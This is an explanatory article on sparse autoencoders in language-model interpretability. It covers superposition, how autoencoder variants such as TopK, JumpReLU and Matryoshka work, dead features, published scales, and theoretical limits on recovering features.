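# Sparse autoencoders with more features than neurons: how they work and what testing each feature shows

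## Why neurons alone are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger one computes. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The list typically has several times as many items as the layer has neurons, and researchers hope that each item stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or the language of court cases. They took up the method because neurons, the most obvious units to examine, turned out to be hard to read.

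### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the final total.

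A block has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP layer. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies every number in the residual stream by a learned weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation, times one fixed vector, to the residual stream. A layer of n neurons gives n activations for each token, which form an activation vector of length n.

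Only some vectors in a transformer are worth reading number by number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply a vector such as a word embedding by a random invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow. Every coordinate would change, but the network would behave identically. The same is true of the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect one of its coordinates to have a meaning of its own. In the MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the same change would alter the network's behavior. This makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron represents, though the answer may not be simple.

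A layer of neurons is hard to understand without some such division into parts. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, a layer of 512 neurons would have about 10^154 possible states. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) see no way to search or list that many states unless the space breaks down into components that people can understand one at a time. Given such components, an engineer could watch for a particular one while the model is in use, work out how much it contributed to an answer, or change its value and get a predictable change in behaviour. These uses all require that the meaning of one component not depend on the values of the others, a condition Elhage and colleagues call decomposability.

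### Polysemantic neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons, about as simple as a language model with an MLP layer can be. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages a browser sends to request a web page. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

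A high activation indicates that one of the four kinds of text is probably present, but to find out which, the reader has to look at other neurons, which may be polysemantic too. Switching the neuron off is also imprecise, because it interferes with the model's handling of both citations and Korean. The textbook example of a polysemantic neuron in image recognition is one in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. However, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its classic examples and that most neurons in modern language models are readable.

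### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis is an explanation for why training produces neurons like these. Elhage and colleagues developed it from earlier speculation, and it shaped the field after 2022. It holds that a network represents more variables than it has neurons by giving each variable its own direction in the space of activation vectors and letting the directions overlap. A true feature is a variable that the network itself is assumed to represent. Experimenters know the true features in a simulation because they choose them, but the true features of a real language model are hypothetical.

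The hypothesis makes two assumptions. The first is that true features correspond to directions. If the i-th true feature has direction w_i and strength z_i on some input, the activation vector is z_1·w_1 + z_2·w_2 + …, summed over all true features. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent single words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". A neuron that stands for exactly one true feature is a special case, in which w_i points along that neuron's own axis.

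The other requirement is sparsity, meaning that only a few true features are active on any one input. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. It has room for many more that are nearly at right angles, though a network may not be able to use them all. A measurement along one of these directions also picks up a little of every other active true feature whose direction overlaps with it, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference stays small when few true features are active, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter much of it out.

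In their smallest experiment, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs with five true features of unequal importance. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the five values into two numbers and then recover them, using the same weights in reverse, a constant offset and a ReLU. It was trained to minimize the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network, without the ReLU, stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however often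 they are zero.

The geometry of the pentagon explains why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one true feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbour gives 0.31 and a measurement along either of the other two directions gives −0.81. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU turns all four of these false readings into zero. But if two true features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum has length 0.62 and points along the direction between them. The two stored numbers are then the same as if the true feature in that direction were active alone at 0.62, so no computation on them can distinguish the two cases. This makes the storage scheme useless when all the true features are always active, but when each is zero 90% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs,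 and the errors are rare enough to tolerate.

So ordinary training can produce superposition, but that doesn't show whether it happens on a large scale in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two true features, whose directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the layer has room for both features without overlap. Both neurons still change with both features, because the directions do not line up with the neurons. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition without mentioning neurons. Its definition requires that the directions overlap and that a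 decoder can recover each true feature separately, to within some tolerance.

Bricken and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Their hypothetical model has one neuron, which either fires or does not. Every input belongs to exactly one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C or D, and each context has its own correct next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over inputs.

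Suppose first that the neuron fires only on A. The model then predicts the right token with certainty on a quarter of the inputs, so its loss there is zero. On the other three quarters it has to split its probability evenly over three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3, and the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower in the second case because a neuron that separates the contexts into two equal groups carries more information than one that picks out a single context.

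Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they tried to build language models that were readable from the start. In some attempts they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, and the group gave up on the approach. The result of the thought experiment depends on the kind of loss, though. If the imaginary model were trained on the squared error of its predicted probabilities, the two arrangements would tie, at 0.5 each. A sparse autoencoder is trained on squared error, so the pressure that mixes contexts in the language model need not mix them again in the autoencoder.

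The cause of polysemanticity affects whether the inputs that activate a neuron can be separated. Under superposition, the citations and the Korean text have different directions across the whole layer, so a suitable method could separate them. In the one-neuron example, A and B produce the same activation, so no analysis of the layer can distinguish them.

### From sparse coding to language models

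The mathematical problem of separating overlapping directions came from the study of vision before it was applied to language models. In June 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* examined why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and penalised both the squared error of the reconstruction and the spreading of activity over many patterns. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges much like those the cells prefer. When they built artificial images from known components, the procedure also recovered those components.

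Their algorithm allowed for more patterns than the data has dimensions, which is called an overcomplete set, although the main run had only 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied the overcomplete case. When patterns overlap, many combinations of them can produce the same image, and the sparsity penalty selects one that uses few patterns. The strength of one pattern then depends on which others are available to represent the same image, so the code is no longer a purely linear function of its input. Statisticians and engineers developed the general problem as dictionary learning, which means finding a list of directions such that each vector in a large set is approximately a sum of a few of them.

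If the superposition hypothesis is right, activation vectors are sums of this kind. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture drew the connection in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activation vectors from twice as many true features as dimensions and trained a very simple network to reconstruct them under a sparsity penalty. To their "slight surprise", the network learned the true directions rather than another set that reconstructed the data equally well. The results on a small six-layer language model looked different enough from the artificial case that the researchers called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

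Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method widely known. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small public models, where there had been little reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything. Bricken and colleagues applied it to the 512 neurons of their one-block transformer, using activations from 8 billion tokens. They had first tried several classical dictionary-learning methods. They settled on the autoencoder because it could handle so much data, and because they worried that a more powerful method might extract information from the activations that the transformer itself cannot use.

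Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is called a learned feature, or just a feature. It has a direction in activation space and a strength on each input. The dictionary is the full list of k directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and most closely examined one with 4,096, or eight for every neuron. Many of those features were far easier to describe than the neurons.

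Researchers still dispute how much the discovery of readable features shows about how networks work. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), it is unclear how much, if at all, this discovery supports the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a good decomposition: people can say when each feature is active, they can say what each feature does to the output, and the features together account for a substantial part of what the layer does. The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers can test the first two conditions on one feature at a time, but must test the third on the whole set.

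A dictionary can reconstruct a layer perfectly, contain only readable features, and still misdescribe how the layer represents information. Suppose a layer represents colour and shape separately, with true features for red, blue, circle and square, each either fully on or off. A dictionary could instead contain red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. It would reproduce every activation vector for a coloured shape, using one active feature where the network has two. Each feature would be easy to name and would fire exactly when its name applied. Examining the red-square feature on its own would not reveal that the network has no variable for red squares.

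## How a sparse autoencoder turns n activations into k features

A sparse autoencoder trains on a large set of unlabeled activation vectors. Its features are whatever directions let it reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. Whether it learns separate features for "red" and "square" or a single feature for "red square" therefore depends on the training procedure, and above all on how that procedure limits the number of features used for each vector.

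### From activations to strengths and back

The first step is to run the language model on a large amount of text and store the activation vectors of one layer. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They took the vectors for 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch would mix many kinds of text. They trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of these vectors, in batches of 8,192, using each vector only once. The language model does not change during this training.

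Researchers usually rescale the activation vectors first, because their typical length can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) scales each layer's vectors to an average squared length of 1, which makes it possible to reuse training settings across layers.

The autoencoder handles one vector x at a time. It first subtracts a bias b_d, a list of n numbers that stands for a typical activation vector. Bricken and colleagues start this bias at the geometric median of the data, a kind of average that outliers barely move, and training adjusts it from there. The encoder then multiplies the result by a matrix W_e with k rows and n columns. Each row holds the n weights of one feature, so the multiplication gives k numbers. The encoder adds a second bias b_e, which has one number per feature, and applies the ReLU. This gives f, the list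 of k feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder multiplies f by a matrix W_d with n rows and k columns and adds the first bias back:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d = b_d + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_k·d_k

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and column i of W_d is d_i, the direction of feature i. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, each of the two matrices has about 2.1 million weights.

The decoder is linear apart from the constant b_d. Each feature adds its strength times its direction, regardless of the other features' strengths. The ReLU makes the encoder nonlinear, so doubling x can switch on a feature that was off, and adding two input vectors generally doesn't just add their feature strengths. One number and one direction therefore describe what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, but its strength depends on everything in x that overlaps with its row of encoder weights.

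Training then compares x̂ with x and adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce a loss. In the original design, the loss for one vector is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the n activations. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a higher λ switches more features off but makes the reconstruction worse, and a lower λ does the reverse. No term of the loss measures whether a person can name a feature or whether the language model uses it. The squared error depends on all k features together, so training never evaluates a feature on its own.

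The penalty depends only on the strengths f_i, while the reconstruction depends on the products f_i·d_i. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would therefore halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without switching off a single feature. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues keep every column of the decoder at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

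Researchers have also disagreed about whether the encoder needs separate weights from the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in both, which halves the memory and makes clear which direction belongs to each feature. Sharing them did no harm on the residual stream but somewhat reduced performance on MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues trained separate encoder and decoder matrices. Their autoencoder learned several features for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with nearly identical decoder directions. The encoder directions of these features were further apart, which helped the autoencoder tell similar inputs from one another. The two directions can differ because a feature's own direction is best for reconstruction, but the best direction for detecting it avoids interference from similar features.

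### An example with two neurons and three features

For example, with n = 2 and k = 3, the three feature directions could be d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, 0.866) and d_3 = (−1/2, −0.866), which all have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. In this example, the encoder uses the same directions and both biases are zero. A feature's strength is then the sum of each number in the input times the matching number in the feature's direction, or zero if that sum is negative.

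For the input (2, 0), the totals are 2, −1 and −1, so the strengths are (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2·d_1 = (2, 0), which equals the input. Two neurons can represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

Now suppose the first two features are both active at strength 1. Their sum is (0.5, 0.866), the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the strengths are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The autoencoder activates the right features but at half their strength, because d_1 and d_2 point partly away from each other and each lowers the other's total by 0.5. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433), half the input.

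Separate encoder weights would not solve this. Feature 1's row of encoder weights would have to give 1 on d_1 and 0 on both d_2 and d_3 to produce the correct strength whenever feature 1 is active alone or with one other feature. But the three directions add up to zero, so the three results must also add up to zero, and 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The dictionary is perfect in this example, and a slower procedure that searched for the best strengths for each input separately would find (1, 1, 0). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats encoder errors as a separate problem from dictionary errors.

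If all three features are active at strength 1, their sum is (0, 0). The encoder then outputs zero for every feature and the decoder returns (0, 0), so the squared error is zero even though the autoencoder has missed all three features. No other method could detect them from this layer's activations, which are the same as when no feature is active.

Adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the vector, so the strengths (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all give (2, 0). But if at least one strength must be zero, only (2, 0, 0) is possible, and every vector in the plane has exactly one solution. Two numbers can therefore determine three strengths, as long as the three features are never all active together.

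### What the sparsity penalty does

The L1 penalty builds this condition into training. If c is the amount added to each of the three strengths in the example, they total 2 + 3c, which is smallest when c is zero. The squared error is zero for all of the solutions, so minimizing it alone would not favor any of them.

The same problem arises whenever k is greater than n. Without a penalty, an autoencoder with k = 2n could give each neuron two features, one for values above the bias and one for values below it. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly, but its features would only copy the neurons, including the polysemantic ones.

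A more direct penalty would be the number of active features, which researchers call L0. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, cannot use L0 directly. It changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but a small change in a feature's strength almost never changes the count, so the count doesn't indicate which direction to move. The L1 penalty works as a substitute because it falls steadily as a feature's strength falls to zero, but it penalises a feature for being strong as well as for being active.

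The penalty shrinks feature strengths. Suppose one feature is active with a true strength of 2, and λ is 0.4. The loss at strength f is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8. For a feature that overlaps with no other, the reduction is λ/2, or 0.2 here, whatever the true strength. A feature with a true strength of 0.5 drops to 0.3, and one below 0.2 drops to zero.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect in trained autoencoders by keeping the dictionary and the choice of active features fixed and searching for the strengths that minimized the squared error. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's. Using them improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to an autoencoder trained without the penalty. Shi and colleagues report something similar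 for the Gated autoencoder, an early fix that determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Most of its gain came from better feature directions, and only a small part from corrected strengths. The penalty evidently distorts the dictionary as well as the strengths.

One such distortion affects the coloured shapes. Suppose the true features for red and square have directions at right angles, and both are active at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each has a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single red-square feature, pointing halfway between them, represents the same vector with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly, so the second has the lower loss even though it misdescribes the network. Penalising the number of active features instead would still favour the second dictionary, which has one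 active feature where the first has two.

The size of the dictionary limits how many combined features the autoencoder can learn. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones, so a larger k leaves more room for combined features. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. They thought the L1 penalty might be partly responsible. They also suspected that the language model itself represents some of these combinations, because a unit for "the" in a physics text can sharpen the next-word prediction more than separate units for the word and the subject can.

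### Dead features

Many features stop responding to any input during training. When the ReLU outputs zero for an input, a small change in the feature's weights doesn't change the output, so the weights get no gradient from that input. A feature that is off on every input gets no gradient at all and usually stays off, and researchers call it dead. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of about 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million.

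Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features. At four points early in training, they looked for features that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They then measured the loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input at random for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that input. They scaled the drawn input to unit length and used it as the feature's new decoder direction. They set the feature's encoder row to the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and reset the feature's encoder bias to zero.

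This restarts each dead feature where the dictionary performs worst. The short encoder row makes the feature fire weakly at first, so it does not disturb the others. The procedure worked better than leaving the dead features alone or giving them new random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down when the group resampled too often.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. Instead of resampling, they started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

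A feature can fire without being useful, so a count of live features can include many that are not. Bricken and colleagues also found a group of features active on roughly one token in 10 million. They could interpret almost none of them, and concluded that the group was an artifact of training rather than a property of the language model. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-block model, found no dead features, but more than half of his features fired extremely rarely. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

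### Other ways to choose the active features

Most later designs keep the two matrices but change how the autoencoder decides which features are active. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features. The encoder computes its k numbers, keeps the s largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error plus the extra term for dead features. Removing the penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage, and in the test with re-optimised strengths, the strengths of TopK autoencoders showed no tendency to rise. Researchers can also choose s directly instead of trying several values of λ to get the sparsity they want.

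The quota is the same for every token, though some tokens may carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the quota to a whole batch instead. If the batch has B tokens, the autoencoder keeps the B·s largest strengths in the batch, so s becomes the average number of active features per token. In one of the paper's autoencoders, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which gives the model almost no information.

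With a quota for the whole batch, the features active on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. This is acceptable during training but would make the results impossible to interpret afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest feature strength kept in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that with this threshold, the features active on an input no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

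*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate threshold for each feature from the start. Its JumpReLU function sets a number to zero if it is below the threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose the encoder gives 2 when a feature is present and 0.15 when interference from other features produces a false reading. A plain ReLU keeps both. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes the false reading but also reduces the true one to 1.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 removes the false reading and leaves the true one at 2.

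The penalty in a JumpReLU autoencoder is λ times the number of active features, regardless of how strongly each one is active. This L0 count gives gradient descent no direction, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues look at many inputs at once. Raising a feature's threshold slightly almost never makes a difference on a single input, but over a large batch it switches the feature off on the few inputs where its reading was just above the old threshold. Each of these adds some squared error and reduces the penalty by λ, and the balance between the two shows which way to move the threshold. They estimate this balance using only the inputs whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

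For a feature that overlaps with no other, dropping a strength of θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 0.04 the threshold is 0.2, as in the shrinkage example, but a feature with a true strength of 2 now keeps its full strength. However, researchers again have to find the λ that gives the sparsity they want. McDougall and colleagues reduce this problem with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the number of active features and a target.

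All these autoencoders use one matrix multiplication followed by a selection, so none of them can solve the half-strength problem in the two-neuron example. There is also no simple ranking among them. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both language models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU. But when the reconstructions replaced the activations in the larger model, Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK hurt the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active features. Simulations, where the true features are known, also reveal differences between the designs that reconstruction error does not, and Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that reconstruction alone cannot rank them.

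Gao and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. A dictionary of unlimited size could have a direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature, which is the best possible score on both parts of the loss, but it would show nothing about how the network is organised.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Changing the selection rule does not remove the advantage of combined features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) show how this advantage damages general features. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model that writes children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature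 no longer fired on "Lily" because a new feature for that name fired instead, an effect called feature absorption. A Lily feature whose direction already includes "female" allows one feature to be active instead of two, so the loss is lower when the general feature does not fire.

Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the general feature would see female words and might never notice that one was missing. Examining the two features together reveals the missing word, as does testing the general feature on a list of names chosen in advance.

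The Matryoshka design, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts the features in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest consists of the first m_1 features, the next of the first m_2, and so on up to all k. Each has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the features that come after it, and the loss adds up the squared errors:

L = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_r‖²

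where r is the number of nested dictionaries and x̂_j is the reconstruction from the first m_j features. If the feature for female words comes early and the one for "Lily" comes late, the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the name without the Lily feature. Silence from the general feature would then add to their error, so it has to keep firing.

According to Shi and colleagues, the change cut a measure of absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity. The measure uses features for the first letter of a word, because it is easy to check which words these features miss. The change also lowered explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, by two percentage points. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with the features ordered, nothing in the design ensures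 that a second training run, or a run at another sparsity, will produce the same features.

### The scales reached

The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 256 times as many features as neurons, a ratio called the expansion factor. They were unsure whether the method would work on commercial models. They calculated that for a layer of 10,000 neurons and an expansion factor of 100, the autoencoder would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might take more compute than training the language model itself.

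Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and they expected to find abstract features there. Their three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the expansion factors are unknown.

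In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. In the GPT-4 family, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as k to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary took about 1.6 times as many tokens. Larger language models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of features active.

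The large open releases since then cover more models and layers with smaller dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues combined JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. They trained dictionaries of up to about 256,000 features at three places in every layer, and of up to about 1 million at four chosen depths. Alibaba Cloud released Qwen-Scope in 2026, with 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. These autoencoders were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth as many as Bricken and colleagues used for a one-block model. The set for Qwen3-30B-A3B has dictionaries of about 128,000 features.

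Gemma Scope 2 also includes two related types of model, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features describe a computation rather than a single set of activations. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers, or of several models, with one shared set of features.

Researchers choose k before training, so these sizes don't estimate how many true features a model has. The autoencoder fills as much of the dictionary as it can. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet were live, and some of those may be near-duplicates or combinations of others. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the first Gemma Scope release that a dictionary of 30 million would not show that a model has 30 million features.

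## Can the true features be recovered? Theory and simulated data

There is a mathematical limit on how many true features a layer could hold. Suppose a layer has n neurons and k true features, each with its own direction, and at most s of these features are active on any input. An ideal dictionary would have one learned feature for each true feature, so for now k will mean the number of learned features as well as true ones.

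### How many features n neurons can hold

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a short list of measurements. Here the long list holds the k strengths, and the measurements are the n activations. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that, for suitable directions, it is enough for n to be some constant times s·log(k/s). Their method finds the list of strengths with the smallest total among those that reproduce the activation vector exactly. The L1 penalty rests on the same idea, but this method needs a separate search for every vector.

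By this formula, a layer can hold a great many features because k appears only inside the logarithm. A tenfold increase in k adds only about 2.3·s to s·ln(k/s), or about 46 when s is 20.

Neither a language model nor a sparse autoencoder runs such a search, because neurons and encoder rows both work with weighted sums. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many neurons are needed to recover the features' strengths using only weighted sums. In their setting, every true feature i has a probe, a list of n weights v_i. The probe's weighted sum of the activations must differ from the feature's strength z_i by less than a tolerance ε on every input with at most s active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that n must be at least of order (s²/log s)·log(k/s), and that order s²·log k is enough, with constants that depend on ε.

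The number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires, but far fewer of them can be active at once. Doubling s roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for a search and roughly quadruples the number needed for weighted sums.

### Interference between probes and directions

If true feature j has direction w_j, the reading of probe i is

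v_i·x = z_1(v_i·w_1) + z_2(v_i·w_2) + … + z_k(v_i·w_k)

where v_i·w_j means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. A perfect probe would have v_i·w_i = 1 and v_i·w_j = 0 for every other feature j. If v_i·w_j is not zero, feature j interferes with the reading of feature i.

Two features can have heavily overlapping directions without interfering. Suppose two neurons hold two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The probes (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) measure both features' strengths correctly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues point out that the direction that represents a feature can differ from the one that detects it, as it did for the base64 features of Bricken and colleagues.

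When there are more features (k) than neurons (n), some interference is unavoidable. To show how many neurons are enough, Garg and colleagues choose the feature directions at random and use each feature's own direction as its probe. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, and the chance of an overlap above μ is at most 2·exp(−nμ²/2). If n is of order (log k)/μ², all pairs will likely overlap by less than μ. In the worst case, all s active features shift a reading in the same direction, by a total of s·μ. Setting μ = ε/s keeps this shift below ε, so n of order s²·(log k)/ε² is enough.

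Choosing better probes cannot reduce the number of neurons needed by much. The overlaps v_i·w_j form a table with k rows and k columns, but at most n of the rows can be linearly independent, because each entry is the dot product of two lists of n numbers. A theorem of Noga Alon's shows that such a table cannot have values near 1 on its diagonal and tiny values everywhere else if n is too small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large group of features and find an interfering pair in each. A counting argument then shows that some feature has at least 2s others that each interfere with it by more than ε/s. At least s of these shift the feature's reading in the same direction, so an input that activates them together at full strength shifts the reading by more than ε.

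Such an input may be rare. If the interference is as often positive as negative, most of it cancels and the total grows with √s instead of s. Then n of order s·log k is enough for most inputs. The squared requirement applies when every input must be read correctly, including those where the interference from the active features adds up instead of cancelling.

Adding a bias and a threshold does not reduce the number of neurons, n, that is needed. A threshold of 0.2 removes a false reading of 0.15, as in the earlier JumpReLU example. But ten interfering features that each contribute 0.15 produce a false reading of 1.5, and a threshold high enough to remove it also removes a true reading of 1. Garg and colleagues proved this in general for features that are either on or off. A bias shifts all of a feature's readings by the same amount, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. So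 if an encoder's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the weighted sum before the bias and ReLU must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. Meeting this condition again requires n of order (s²/log s)·log(k/s). The proof covers encoders that treat each feature separately, so it does not directly apply to TopK, which compares the readings of different features.

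### The amortisation gap

An encoder that computes all strengths in one pass is called amortised, because training it once replaces a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of quality compared with the best sparse strengths for each vector. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best strengths for every activation vector.

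O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual encoder is not flexible enough whenever k is greater than n and at least two features can be active together. Their proof generalises the problem with the three directions in a plane. It can be pictured as a table in which row j lists the encoder's k totals, before the ReLU, when only feature j is active, at strength 1. The number on the diagonal must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, their rows add up. The total for feature i must still be 1, so feature j must contribute exactly zero to it. The same is true of every pair, so the table must have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which makes all k rows independent. But the encoder computes every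 row from n activations, so at most n rows can be independent, which is fewer than k. A JumpReLU leaves the totals of active features unchanged, so it leads to the same contradiction.

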